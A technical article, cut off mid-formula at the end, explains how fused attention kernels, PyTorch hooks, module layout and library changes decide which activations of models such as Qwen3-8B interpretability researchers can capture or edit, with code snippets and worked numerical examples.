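# How Engineering Choices in Model Code Limit Which Internals Researchers Can Inspect

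## What researchers read inside a model, and what makes a value readable

A large language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token, producing many intermediate numbers along the way. Interpretability researchers, who try to find out how a model reaches its answers, spend most of their time reading these numbers and sometimes change them. Some safety monitors also read them while the model is serving users.

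A model's *internals* are its activations, weights and gradients. An *activation* is an intermediate value the model computes for a given input. A *weight* is a number learned in training that stays the same for every input.

In practice, researchers read the values that a running program leaves where other code can access them, although anyone with the model's weights could in principle compute every activation. Engineers write that program mostly for speed. Two programs can run the same weights and produce nearly identical outputs but leave very different sets of values accessible.

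The running example is Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about eight billion parameters that Alibaba's Qwen team released in April 2025. Its layout is typical and its code is public. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 36 layers, each with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads. The configuration file that Qwen published with the weights gives a width of 4,096, a head size of 128, an MLP width of 12,288, and a 16-bit number format called bfloat16.

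### One token through one layer

The token at each position $i$ has a running vector $x_i$ of 4,096 numbers, called the *residual stream*. Every attention and MLP block adds its output to this vector. The steps below follow the description of a generic transformer in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), with Qwen3's variations added.

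1. **Normalization.** The layer divides $x_i$ by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The attention block works on this normalized copy, and the residual stream itself stays as it was.
2. **Queries, keys and values.** Three weight matrices turn the normalized copy into 32 queries, 8 keys and 8 values, each a vector of 128 numbers. Four query heads share each key and value. Qwen3 normalizes the queries and keys once more, then rotates them by angles that depend on the token's position.
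3. **Attention pattern.** For each head, the layer compares the token's query with the key of every token up to and including itself: $a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\,(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{128})$. The numbers inside the softmax are the attention scores. The weights $a_{ij}$ sum to 1 and determine how much token $i$ draws on token $j$. For a prompt of $N$ tokens they form an $N \times N$ matrix, one per head.
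4. **Head outputs.** Each head takes the weighted sum of the values, $z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, which is again 128 numbers.
5. **Output projection.** The layer lays the 32 head outputs end to end and multiplies the resulting 4,096 numbers by a single matrix, $W_O$.
6. **Residual addition.** The layer adds the result to $x_i$.
7. **MLP.** The layer normalizes the updated vector $x$ and expands it to 12,288 numbers twice, through a "gate" matrix and an "up" matrix. It applies a nonlinear function to the gate values, multiplies the two sets entry by entry, and projects the products back down to 4,096: $W_{down}(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{gate}\,x) \odot W_{up}\,x)$. The products are the MLP activations, or neurons. In OpenOneRec's *KSA-4B-base / modeling_qwen3.py*, a modified copy of the standard Qwen3 code, all of this is one line, and the products have no name of their own.
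8. **Second addition.** The layer adds the MLP output to the residual stream, and the next layer starts from the sum.

After layer 36, the model normalizes the vector one last time and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or *logit*, for each vocabulary entry. By then it has computed more than three million numbers for this one token, not counting attention patterns.

### Which methods need which values

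Probes and steering have the most modest requirements. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the situation from an activation, usually the residual stream at one layer. In Qwen3-8B, a probe on one layer needs 8 KB per token. Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream to shift the output in some direction. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the uses that now require internals during live operation, and cites earlier work in which probes flagged high-stakes conversations with far less compute than a second language model would need.

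Circuit analysis asks for much more. Its aim is to work out which heads and neurons carry out a given computation, so it needs attention patterns and MLP activations, often from every layer. A pattern alone can mislead: as Ferrando and colleagues point out, attention weights leave out the size of the vectors they multiply, and a large weight on a tiny value vector moves very little. Researchers therefore want the value vectors as well. They also want each head's separate contribution to the residual stream. Because blocks only ever add to the stream, the final logits split into a sum of terms, one for each of the 1,152 heads, one for each of the 36 MLPs and one for the input embedding. (The split is exact only if the researcher treats the scale of the final normalization as a constant.)

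Attribution methods estimate how much each input token mattered to an output, and many of them need gradients. The simplest takes the gradient of one logit with respect to each token's embedding and uses the gradient's length to measure sensitivity. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives an estimate of the token's importance. Both methods require a backward pass, which works back from the output to the input, and software that only generates text never runs one.

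Attention patterns take up far more memory than the residual stream. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens in Qwen3-8B, the residual stream at the input and after every layer takes about 1.2 GB in bfloat16, while the attention patterns take about 39 GB, more than twice the size of the model's weights. Nearly half of the attention values are zeros, because no token attends to later ones.

### Where a value sits on the GPU

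A GPU has a large main memory and a small, much faster memory on the chip. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for Nvidia's A100. Its main memory holds 40 to 80 GB and moves 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second, while its on-chip memory holds 192 KB for each of 108 processors and moves around 19 terabytes a second. A *kernel* is a single program run on the GPU. It loads its inputs from main memory onto the chip, computes, and writes its outputs back. Any other values it computed are lost when it finishes.

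Code outside a kernel can read only the values that the kernel writes to main memory. *Materializing* a value means writing it there as a tensor, an array that the rest of the program can use. One head's attention pattern for 4,096 tokens is about 170 times the size of the on-chip memory of one of an A100 GPU's processors, so a kernel can hold only a piece of it on the chip at a time.

Most operations in a transformer spend longer waiting for main memory than calculating. Engineers therefore write *fused kernels*, which perform several operations in one pass without writing the intermediate values to main memory. Each skipped write removes a value that a researcher could have read. Kernels for newer hardware still work this way. *MpFA* (2026) describes an attention kernel for Nvidia's current Blackwell chips. The kernel copies in blocks of queries, keys and values, keeps the scores and attention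 weights in a separate on-chip store called tensor memory, and sends only the final results back to main memory.

### Modules, hooks and eager execution

Developers write most open models in PyTorch, a Python framework. A PyTorch model consists of *modules*, which are named parts with their own inputs and outputs. Modules can contain other modules. In Qwen3, for example, the whole MLP is a module, and so is each of the three weight matrices inside it.

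A *hook* is a function that runs when the model reaches a given place and can read or replace the value there. According to PyTorch's *Modules* (2026), a forward pre-hook receives a module's inputs just before the module runs, a forward hook receives its outputs just after, and backward hooks receive gradients. If the hook returns a value, PyTorch uses it in place of the original for the rest of the computation. Hooks are popular largely because researchers can attach them to modules somebody else wrote without editing the model's code.

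*PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, explains how hooks run. A module's author writes a function named `forward()`, but code that uses the module calls the module itself. That call runs the pre-hooks, then `forward()`, then the forward hooks. Code that calls `forward()` directly skips both kinds of hook, and Hugging Face's *Qwen3* documentation page warns that this happens silently.

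Hooks therefore work only when Python makes the call. It does so under *eager execution*, where Python issues one operation at a time, and each operation launches kernels that write its result to main memory before the next operation needs it. Faster ways of running a model, such as replaying a recorded sequence of GPU operations (a CUDA graph), skip the Python call.

Researchers use hooks for *capture*, which copies a value out of the model, or *intervention*, which changes a value while the model runs. *The Hook System*, the manual for the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, gives short examples of both. One call runs the model and returns its logits and a dictionary of activations, indexed by *hook point*, a named place where a hook can attach. Another sets the output of head 3 in layer 5 to zero, then runs the remaining layers. In activation patching, a researcher saves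 the residual stream from one prompt and inserts it into a run on a different prompt to see whether the answer changes.

Intervention is more demanding than capture because the new value has to be in place before the next operation runs. A researcher can capture a missing attention pattern after the run by recomputing it from saved queries and keys. But editing the recomputed pattern has no effect on that run, because the model has already used the original.

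### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Text generation has two phases. In *prefill*, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together. In *decode*, it generates new tokens one step at a time, and each new token attends to all earlier ones. To avoid recomputing the earlier tokens' keys and values at every step, the program keeps them in main memory, in the *KV cache*. For Qwen3-8B, the cache takes about 147 KB per token, or 0.6 GB for 4,096 tokens. It would take four times as much if each of the 32 query heads had its own key and value.

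Prefill computes full square attention patterns and a residual-stream vector for every prompt token at each layer. Each decode step adds only one row to each pattern and one vector per layer, so a researcher who wants a record of the whole answer has to capture them at every step. The cache stores only keys and values, not the residual stream. A researcher who decides 500 tokens into an answer that she needs the prompt's residual stream at layer 20 must run the prompt again, unless she saved those vectors the first time.

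### Stored, unstored and never computed

A transformer's equations define many more values than any program keeps. A given implementation handles each value in one of three ways.

- **It computes the value and stores it.** The residual stream after layer 20 sits in main memory as an ordinary tensor, because the kernels of layer 21 have to load it from there.
- **It computes the value but never stores it.** A fused attention kernel works out the attention pattern piece by piece on the chip and writes only the head outputs to main memory.
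- **It never computes the value.** One head's own contribution to the residual stream is a well-defined vector, but the layer multiplies all 32 head outputs by $W_O$ together and produces only their sum.

The work needed to read a value depends on whether the program stores it, computes it without storing it, or never computes it. A stored value only has to be copied. To read an unstored one, a researcher has to rewrite the kernel, switch to a slower kernel that stores the value, or recompute it from its inputs. A value that the program never computes is often easy to obtain. For example, Ferrando and colleagues split $W_O$ into one block per head, and multiplying a head's output by its block gives that head's contribution. In Qwen3-8B, each block has 128 rows. A researcher who has the head outputs and the weights can do this arithmetic outside the program. Gradients are the exception because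 they require the computation of a whole backward pass.

These categories describe implementations, so the same value in the same model can move between them. Hugging Face's documentation page *Attention backends* explains that all the attention implementations in the Transformers library perform the same computation, but the basic one materializes the full attention matrix. A user can switch implementations by changing one argument. With the basic version, the library will return Qwen3-8B's attention patterns on request as 36 tensors, one per layer. With a FlashAttention-family kernel, what *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) calls the "score and probability matrices" do not have to be written to main memory.

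Capturing a value can move it from one category to another. Yu and colleagues placed capture points throughout a layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller model from the same family as the running example. The model ran in vLLM, a serving engine (software that runs a model for many users at high speed). They could read the value vectors, head outputs and MLP activations without changing a single bit of the model's output, but they could not read attention scores or patterns without changing the kernel. Reading queries and keys was possible, but it changed the output slightly in bfloat16. A capture point forces the value into main memory in the model's storage format, which breaks up operations that the compiler would otherwise fuse. The difference disappeared when the model ran in 32-bit precision.

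Even a stored value may be hard to access. In OpenOneRec's copy of the Qwen3 code, a plain Python function rotates the queries and keys. Under eager execution, its results are ordinary tensors in main memory, but no module outputs them, so a forward hook has nothing to attach to. Only the rotated keys appear later in the KV cache, where researchers can read them.

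## Module boundaries: how the layout of the code decides what a hook can reach

Qwen3's rotated queries and keys are stored in main memory, but a forward hook cannot read them because no module returns them. This kind of obstacle depends on how the model's author divided the code into modules and has little to do with GPU speed. Two authors can divide the same equations differently.

### How a forward hook runs

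Suppose a researcher wants the MLP's output at layer 20 of Qwen3-8B under eager execution.

1. She calls `register_forward_hook(fn)` on that layer's MLP module. PyTorch adds `fn` to the module's own collection of hooks and returns a handle for removing it later.
2. During the run, the layer's code reaches `self.mlp(x)`. Python turns this into a call to `__call__`, a method that every PyTorch module inherits.
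3. `__call__` passes `x` to `forward()`, receives the result and runs `fn(module, args, output)`.
4. The layer gets `output`, or the tensor that `fn` returned in its place.

When the hook `fn` runs, `__call__` has only the inputs and output of `forward()`. The intermediate results were in local variables, which Python discards when the function returns.

A hook receives only a module's positional arguments unless the researcher registers it with `with_kwargs=True`, according to the PyTorch documentation that Deepchecks reproduces. Hugging Face's Qwen3 layer passes the hidden states to its attention module by keyword, so a default hook there receives an empty tuple for its `args`. A forward hook also runs after `forward()`, so researchers who want to change the input to that computation need a pre-hook.

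A global forward hook runs after every module in the program. PyTorch's documentation for *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* says it is only for debugging and profiling. It is useful for listing the module outputs in an unfamiliar model, but it can't reach intermediate values inside `forward()` either.

### Values that fall between modules

Here is an MLP like Qwen3's, written out one step per line:

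```python
def forward(self, x):
    gate = self.gate_proj(x)        # output of a module: hook gate_proj
    act  = F.silu(gate)             # plain function: no hook reaches act
    prod = act * self.up_proj(x)    # input of a module: pre-hook down_proj
    return self.down_proj(prod)
```

A hook on `gate_proj` reads `gate`. On the next line, a plain function computes `act`, which goes straight into a multiplication, so it is neither the input nor the output of any module. The products on the third line also come from a plain operation, but they are the input to `down_proj`. People often overlook that a pre-hook on `down_proj` can therefore read or replace these neurons.

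Hugging Face's version of this MLP does the same mathematics but applies the nonlinearity through a module, `self.act_fn`, so a hook can read `act`.

The remedy is to pass the value through a module that does nothing:

```python
self.hook_act = nn.Identity()        # in __init__
act = self.hook_act(F.silu(gate))    # in forward
```

An ordinary forward hook on `hook_act` can now capture or replace `act`. TransformerLens builds its hook points this way, as identity modules with fixed names, and can remove the hooks automatically after a run. Yu and colleagues also insert a module with two lines of code, but theirs launches a GPU copy instead of calling a Python function, and it captures values without changing the original tensor.

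Inserting modules means editing the model's source and keeping the edited copy up to date. Hooks can also interfere with compilation because, according to PyTorch, `torch.compile` has to run some modules outside the compiled graph if they have a hook.

Sometimes a researcher can avoid the edit. To read `act`, she can compute it from a captured `gate`. To set `act` to a chosen value, she can save the output of `up_proj`, multiply it by that value, and use a pre-hook to pass the product to `down_proj`. Changing `gate` instead won't work if the chosen value is below about −0.28, the minimum of SiLU.

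Other values in a Qwen3 layer come from plain operations too:

- **The residual stream between attention and the MLP.** The layer computes it with a `+` sign. It is the input to the second normalization module, so a pre-hook there can read it.
- **The attention scores before the softmax.** In *How to access raw attention logits?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user asks for these, and the reply suggests forking the library or using PyTorch hooks. In the current Qwen3 code, a plain function computes both the scores and the softmax, so no hook sees the scores directly. Hooks can only collect the ingredients, and the researcher has to apply the rotation and multiply queries by keys herself.
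- **The rotated queries and keys.** Some code used to reach the rotation through an attribute of the attention module, `self.rotary_fn`. Hugging Face's *Release v5.6.0* lists the removal of that attribute as a breaking change, and such code now has to call the function directly.

### Packed projections

Many implementations compute queries, keys and values with one large matrix multiplication instead of three smaller ones. GPT-2 does this, and so does *modeling sagelite*, the code for a family of embedding models, where the relevant line is:

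```python
query, key, value = self.c_attn(hidden_states).split(self.hidden_size, dim=2)
```

`c_attn` computes the queries, keys and values together, so there is no separate query module to hook. A hook on `c_attn` gets one tensor three times the model's width, which the researcher has to split. If Qwen3-8B's projections were packed this way, each token would have 6,144 numbers, with 4,096 for the queries and 1,024 each for the keys and values. A hook can edit one slice and return the whole tensor, so packing adds very little work once the researcher knows the order.

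The order varies, though. GPT-NeoX, an older open model, arranges its packed output by head: the first head's query, key and value, then the second head's, and so on. The first third of that tensor has the right shape for the queries but holds the queries, keys and values of the first third of the heads. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* gives packed models separate hook points for queries, keys and values, each already divided by head, so researchers don't have to separate them by hand.

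Microsoft's Phi-3 also computes the gate and up projections with one matrix and then splits the result in half, and vLLM does the same for Qwen3. In Qwen3-8B, the packed output has 24,576 numbers per token. OpenAI's gpt-oss models alternate gate and up values instead, so code that splits the tensor in half mixes the two without raising an error.

### Stacked experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with many smaller ones, the *experts*, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 per token. The layer's output is a weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs, $y = \sum_{e} r_e\,E_e(x)$, where $r_e$ is the router's weight for expert $e$.

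If each expert is its own module, a hook on expert 17 captures the tokens routed to that expert and its output for them. Newer code usually stacks all the experts' weights in one tensor, with one slice per expert, and runs the experts from a single module. A hook on that module captures the module's input $x$ and output $y$, but a hook can't be attached to expert 17 because it is no longer a separate module.

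Stacking often reorders the tokens as well. In the Qwen3 mixture-of-experts code from EasyDeL, a JAX library, each stacked projection takes the hidden states and the size of each expert's group of tokens, so row 5 of a value captured there may not belong to token 5. A researcher needs the group sizes and the sorting order to put the rows back in their original order.

There are two ways to get a single expert's output back. She can capture $x$ and the router's choices, then apply the expert's slice of the weights to the tokens it received. Or she can replace the stacked module with one that runs the experts one at a time. Hugging Face's *model output tracing* uses such a replacement as its example of how to swap a class throughout a model. The second way is slower, but it also allows intervention. (Fused expert kernels add a further difficulty, since they may not store the intermediate values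 at all.)

The routing choices are easier to capture. Hugging Face's *[Doc] MoE routing capture and replay recipe* records them with the library's existing capture tools and can force a later run to repeat them. The developers first wrote this into the model files, then removed it and published instructions instead.

### Recovering one head's contribution

No hook can capture one head's contribution to the residual stream, because the layer computes only the sum over all heads. The per-head blocks of $W_O$ recover it. If $z_i^h$ is head $h$'s output for token $i$ and $W_O^h$ is that head's block, then

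$$
[z_i^1, \ldots, z_i^{32}]\,W_O \;=\; \sum_{h=1}^{32} z_i^h\,W_O^h ,
$$

and head $h$'s contribution is $z_i^h W_O^h$. The head outputs are the input to the projection module, `o_proj`, so a pre-hook has everything it needs:

```python
def per_head(module, args):                       # pre-hook on o_proj
    z = args[0].unflatten(-1, (32, 128))          # batch, tokens, heads, 128
    W = module.weight.unflatten(-1, (32, 128))    # 4096, heads, 128
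    saved.append(torch.einsum("bthd,ohd->btho", z, W))
```

PyTorch stores the matrix transposed, so the code slices columns where the formula has rows. The 32 results add up to the module's output, apart from rounding. If the projection has a bias, the sum omits it, because the bias belongs to no head.

It is better to save the head outputs, $z$, and do this multiplication only when needed, because $z$ takes 8 KB per token per layer in bfloat16 and the separate contributions take 262 KB. For 4,096 tokens and all 36 layers, the separate contributions take about 39 GB, as much as the attention patterns for the same prompt.

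A hook point's name doesn't reliably indicate which tensor it holds. In TransformerLens's older model class, `hook_result` holds each attention head's separate contribution. The documentation for its newer TransformerBridge lists `hook_result` as an alias for the attention block's combined output, which has no head dimension.

### When a layer's return type changes

Until mid-2025, Qwen and Llama layers in Hugging Face Transformers returned a tuple whose first element was the residual stream. Hook code therefore began with `output[0]`, and researchers copied that line from project to project. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) reports that these layers have returned the tensor itself since version 4.54, and that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

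The bugs are silent because Python allows `[0]` on both types. Take a hook that steers the model by adding a vector `v` at one layer:

```python
def steer(module, args, output):
    h = output[0]   # before 4.54: every prompt, (batch, tokens, 4096)
                    # since 4.54: first prompt only, (tokens, 4096)
    h += v          # v has 4,096 entries and fits both shapes
```

With a batch of eight prompts, the old version steers all eight, but the new one steers only the first. No error appears, and the model's text looks normal. The researcher would probably conclude that steering has a weak effect. If she tests the hook on a single prompt first, it works, because that prompt is the whole batch.

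Capture code can go wrong even with one prompt. `output[0]` still contains all the right numbers, but it has lost the batch dimension, so `h[:, -1]`, which used to select the last token's vector, now selects the last of the 4,096 coordinates for every token.

Hugging Face's release notes, *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, list six breaking changes, but the new return type is not among them. They do describe a cleanup that probably led to it. To make the models' forward functions easier to read, the developers moved the code behind `output_attentions` and `output_hidden_states` out of them. Layers then no longer had to return attention weights on request, so they no longer needed to return a tuple.

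The opposite mismatch is much easier to notice. NVIDIA had published an example with its own Llama layer, which still returned a tuple. Under the new code, the program crashed because the next layer expected a tensor. The fix, *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57* (sbhavani, 2026), puts the change at version 4.57. But sbhavani tested with 4.57.3, which is consistent with the earlier date that Dumas gives.

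One line lets a hook handle both tuple and non-tuple outputs: `h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output`. Dumas's library, nnterp, does this for the user, and its automatic tests caught the change on the day of the release. The check is still necessary because attention modules in the same models continue to return a tuple, with the attention weights as its second element.

### Layers that return the residual stream in two parts

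The one-line check does not help with vLLM. A decoder layer in its Qwen3 code ends like this:

```python
hidden_states = self.mlp(hidden_states)
return hidden_states, residual
```

Here `hidden_states` is only the MLP's output, and `residual` is the stream before the layer adds that output. The next layer does the addition and its own normalization in one kernel, which saves a trip to main memory. At the moment the hook runs, the residual stream after this layer does not exist as a tensor. It is the sum of the two:

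```python
resid = output[0] + output[1]
```

Researchers who carry over `output[0]` from Transformers get only one of the two tensors that the next layer sums. It has the right width and plausible values, so a probe trained on the residual stream will run on it without an error, but its scores will be meaningless. For steering, adding the vector to either tensor is enough because of that sum, and adding it to both applies it twice.

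### Models with several residual streams

Some recent architectures have no single residual stream to read. Google's Gemma 3n keeps four vectors per token. Each layer passes only one of them through attention and the MLP, then uses the result to update all four. In Transformers, a Gemma 3n layer returns a tensor with an extra first dimension of size four, so `output[0]` selects one of the four streams for every prompt in the batch.

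Hyper-connections, which researchers at ByteDance introduced in 2024, mix the streams more thoroughly. Each block $F$ reads a weighted combination of the $n$ streams and writes its output back to all of them:

$$
u = \sum_{k} \alpha_k\,x^{(k)}, \qquad
x^{(k)} \leftarrow \sum_{j} A_{kj}\,x^{(j)} + \beta_k\,F(u).
$$

The model learns the weights $\alpha$, $A$ and $\beta$, and in some versions they also depend on the input. A researcher training a probe has to choose whether to train it on one stream, all the streams concatenated, or the combination $u$ that the block reads. A steering vector added to stream $k$ reaches the next block scaled by $\alpha_k$, so a vector large enough to steer an ordinary model may have almost no effect here.

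Splitting the logits into one term per head and MLP also takes more work. Every later block multiplies an earlier block's output by its own matrix $A$, so the researcher has to capture and apply each of these matrices.

Tools are starting to support models with several residual streams. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026), which announces an interpretability engine from the research platform Neuronpedia, describes 34 standardized hook points that apply across architectures, including these models. Standard names make the values at these points easier to find, but researchers still have to choose which stream to study.

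### What Hugging Face's output flags return

Anyone who needs only residual streams or attention patterns can get them from Transformers with output flags, without writing a hook. The description below comes from Hugging Face's *Model outputs* for version 5.10.2. The newest release listed in Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) is 5.22.0, from October 29, 2026. The breaking changes listed there for 5.21.0 and 5.22.0 do not mention the flags, although the 4.54 notes show that such lists can be incomplete.

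| Flag | What it returns | For Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| `output_hidden_states=True` | The embedding output and the output of every layer | 37 tensors, each batch × tokens × 4,096 |
| `output_attentions=True` | The attention weights of every layer, after the softmax | 36 tensors, each batch × 32 × tokens × tokens |

Without the flags, both fields are `None`. According to the documentation, some models normalize or otherwise process the last hidden state before returning it. Llama and Qwen models have traditionally returned the vector after the final normalization as the last entry in the tuple. The tuple then lacks the raw residual stream after layer 36, but a pre-hook on the final normalization module can capture it.

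Neither flag returns queries, keys, values, head outputs or MLP activations, and neither allows intervention.

The flags now use forward hooks. Each model class declares which module class supplies each field, and the library attaches hooks to every module of that class. A hook can capture the attention weights only because the attention module returns them. If someone replaces the attention class with a custom one and the declaration still names the old class, the hooks never fire. The usual loading function, `from_pretrained`, updates the declarations for replacements registered with the library, but code that builds a model directly has to include that update.

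Until February 2026 the library instead temporarily replaced the `forward()` function of each module it recorded. When two threads ran the same model at once, each overwrote the other's replacements. Cyrilvallez (2026), in *[core] Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation*, the change that introduced the hooks, describes growing memory use and collected outputs that had been "fully random". The developers did not bring the fix to version 4 of the library, so a multi-threaded server still on a late version 4 release can return the wrong internals.

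The hooks add little time on small inputs. With Llama 3.1 8B and two prompts of 56 tokens, a forward pass took 33.3 milliseconds without capture and 34.1 milliseconds with attention weights captured. Recording is thread-safe except in models compiled with `torch.compile`, where it is still reliable only from a single thread.

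## Fused kernels: values computed but never stored

FlashAttention kernels never write the attention pattern to main memory, and most inference software now uses one of them or a similar kernel. These kernels compute correct head outputs without ever holding a complete row of attention weights, even though softmax divides each weight by a sum over the whole row.

### Softmax in one pass

Softmax exponentiates every score in a row and divides each result by their total. The exponentials of large scores would overflow, so software first subtracts the row's maximum from every score. A straightforward implementation reads the row once to find the maximum, again to compute the sum and a third time to divide. *Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (Milakov and Gimelshein, 2018) merges the first two readings by keeping a running maximum and a running sum. When the program reaches a larger score,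 it multiplies the old sum by $e^{\text{old max} - \text{new max}}$, which gives the value the sum would have had if the program had subtracted the new maximum from the start.

FlashAttention treats the head's output the same way. For each query, the kernel keeps a maximum $m$, a sum $\ell$ and an unfinished output $O$ on the chip. It loads the keys and values one tile at a time, computes the scores $s_j$ for that tile, and updates all three:

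$$
m' = \max(m, \max_j s_j), \quad a = e^{m-m'}, \quad \ell' = a\,\ell + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}, \quad O' = a\,O + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}\,v_j .
$$

It starts from $m=-\infty$, $\ell=0$ and $O=0$. After the last tile, the head's output is $O/\ell$. Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, moved this division to the very end, because ordinary arithmetic on an A100 is 16 times more expensive than arithmetic inside a matrix multiplication. (The algorithm printed there inverts the factor $a$ in the output update. The formula in *FlashAttention-4*, a later version for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, has it the right way up.)

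Here is a case small enough to do by hand. A query has three keys with scores $\ln 2$, $0$ and $\ln 4$, and the values are single numbers: 7, 14 and 21. The exponentials of the scores are 2, 1 and 4, so ordinary softmax gives the weights 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7, and the output is 2 + 2 + 12 = 16. The kernel processes the first two keys as one tile and the third as another:

| | After tile 1 | After tile 2 |
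|---|---|---|
| Maximum $m$ | $\ln 2$ | $\ln 4$ |
| Correction $a$ | 0 | 1/2 |
| Exponentials for this tile | 1 and 1/2 | 1 |
| Sum $\ell$ | 3/2 | 3/4 + 1 = 7/4 |
| Unfinished output $O$ | 7 + 7 = 14 | 7 + 21 = 28 |

The kernel gets the correct result, 28 ÷ (7/4) = 16, but it never computes the weights 2/7 and 1/7. While the first two scores are on the chip, the kernel has not reached the third, so it can only compute 1 and 1/2 for them. By the time it has the final sum, it has overwritten those numbers. The GPU's registers therefore do not contain the attention pattern at any instant.

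Even the provisional numbers differ between kernel versions. The kernel in *FlashAttention-4* skips the correction when the maximum rises only slightly, and it approximates some of the exponentials with a polynomial. In models where tokens attend only to earlier tokens, Dao's kernel also skips any tile whose keys all come after its queries, which leaves nearly half of a long prompt's attention pattern uncomputed.

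### What storing the pattern would cost

For a prompt of 8,192 tokens in Qwen3-8B, one layer's attention patterns take 32 × 8,192² × 2 bytes, or about 4.3 GB, while the attention block's output takes 67 MB. The patterns for all 36 layers take 155 GB, more than any A100 holds.

The ratio of pattern size to output size is the prompt length divided by the head size, so it is 64 here and grows with the prompt. At 131,072 tokens, which the *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives as the model's context length, one layer's patterns would take up 1.1 TB.

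Writing and rereading all this is slow. Dao and colleagues timed the attention of a GPT-2-sized model on an A100, with 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Standard attention moved 40.3 GB to and from main memory and took 41.7 milliseconds for a forward and backward pass. FlashAttention moved 4.4 GB and took 7.3 milliseconds, although it did 13% more arithmetic because its backward pass recomputes the attention weights instead of loading them. Researchers who want to inspect those weights can recompute them the same way.

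### Rebuilding the pattern from queries and keys

For each query and head, Dao's kernel writes one extra number to main memory: $L_i = m + \log \ell$, the logarithm of the sum of $e^{s_{ij}}$ over all keys $j$. If $s_{ij}$ is the scaled and masked score, then

$$
P_{ij} = e^{\,s_{ij} - L_i} .
$$

In the worked example, $L = \ln 4 + \ln(7/4) = \ln 7$, and the first weight is $e^{\ln 2 - \ln 7} = 2/7$. With a stored $L_i$, as *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) points out, a later kernel can recover any single weight by computing its score again. In Qwen3-8B that takes 128 multiplications and one exponential. Without $L_i$, the researcher has to compute the scores for the whole row, which is still cheap if she only needs a few rows:

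```python
def pattern_row(q, k, i):        # q: (32, tokens, 128); k: (8, tokens, 128)
    k = k[:, :i+1].repeat_interleave(4, dim=0)     # 4 query heads share a key
    s = torch.einsum("hd,hjd->hj", q[:, i].float(), k.float()) / 128**0.5
    return s.softmax(dim=-1)     # row i of all 32 patterns
```

The queries and keys of all 36 layers take up 3 GB for 8,192 tokens, about a fiftieth of what the attention patterns take up. If a researcher only wants to know what the last token attended to, its rows of the patterns in every head and layer come to 19 MB. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring plug-in that captures queries and keys and recomputes the pattern for chosen heads.

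The rebuilt scores have to include everything the kernel did to the originals. In Qwen3, that means using the queries and keys after they have been normalized and rotated. Some models limit how far back a head can attend, and the mask has to apply the same limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss models add a learned constant to the denominator of each softmax, so their weights sum to less than 1. A researcher who overlooks this will get weights that are too large in every row.

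*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a safety filter for robots that must identify which parts of the camera image a model attended to when it chose an action. Turning off FlashAttention was too slow for real-time control, so hooks save the hidden states that enter each attention module. After the model returns its actions, the filter projects the saved states from one layer into queries and keys, rotates them, and computes only the block of the attention pattern between action tokens and image tokens. This adds one small matrix multiplication and a softmax. The softmax runs over the image tokens alone, so the result shows how attention divides among parts of the image but not what share of the model's total attention went to the image, which would require $L_i$.

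### Getting summaries out of the kernel

Many uses of attention patterns need only a summary of each row, and a modified kernel can compute some summaries as it goes. Entropy, which measures how widely a token spreads its attention, is a good example. Substituting $\log P_{ij} = s_{ij} - L_i$ into the definition gives

$$
H_i = -\sum_j P_{ij} \log P_{ij} = L_i - \sum_j P_{ij}\,s_{ij} ,
$$

so the kernel only has to carry one more running sum and rescale it like the others. *FlashAttention with Statistics*, which uses such features to detect hallucinations, puts entropy, the largest weight and the share of attention on the prompt in this cheapest group. Individual weights, such as a token's attention to itself or to the first token, take one extra score each. Features that depend on the full map still need work and memory that grow with the square of the length.

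Column sums, which measure how much attention a token receives from all the others, are harder to compute than row sums. Each column sum adds weights from different rows, and a row's weights aren't final until the kernel has finished that row. Once the kernel has added unfinished weights from many rows together, it can't correct them separately. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) therefore computes every $L_i$ first and the column sums in a second step.

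A kernel can also export only the large attention weights. *OrigaMI* (2026), a serving system with built-in support for interpretability, replaces FlashAttention with a kernel called FlashInspect whenever an application requests attention weights. The application sets a threshold $\tau$. A row's weights sum to 1, so at most $1/\tau$ of them can exceed the threshold, or 100 per row when $\tau$ is 0.01. During the pass, the kernel keeps every key whose provisional weight is above the threshold. This catches every large weight, because a provisional weight can only fall as the kernel processes more keys. Some of the kept keys end up below the threshold, so the buffer has room for 16 times the maximum, and a second kernel discards the excess. If the buffer overflows, the system marks the output as incomplete.

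Decode kernels store some summaries of attention without any modification. Each request has only one new token, so there are few queries to spread across the GPU, and many kernels divide the earlier tokens into chunks and process these in parallel. In the attention kernel that vLLM adopted from Tencent, each worker writes its chunk's partial output and log-sum $L_c$ to a buffer in main memory, and a second kernel combines them. The share of attention that went to chunk $c$ is $e^{L_c - L}$. In the worked example, tile 1 has $L_c = \ln 3$, so its share is 3/7. The scheduler sets the chunk borders from the lengths of all the requests in the batch, so they rarely match boundaries that matter to a researcher, such as the end of the system prompt.

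### Changing a pattern the kernel never stores

Editing a rebuilt pattern after the run comes too late to change the output. During the run, though, a researcher working under eager execution can correct the head outputs before they reach the output projection. To stop token $i$ from attending to token $j$ in one head, she rebuilds $P_{ij}$ inside a pre-hook on `o_proj` and replaces the head's output with

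$$
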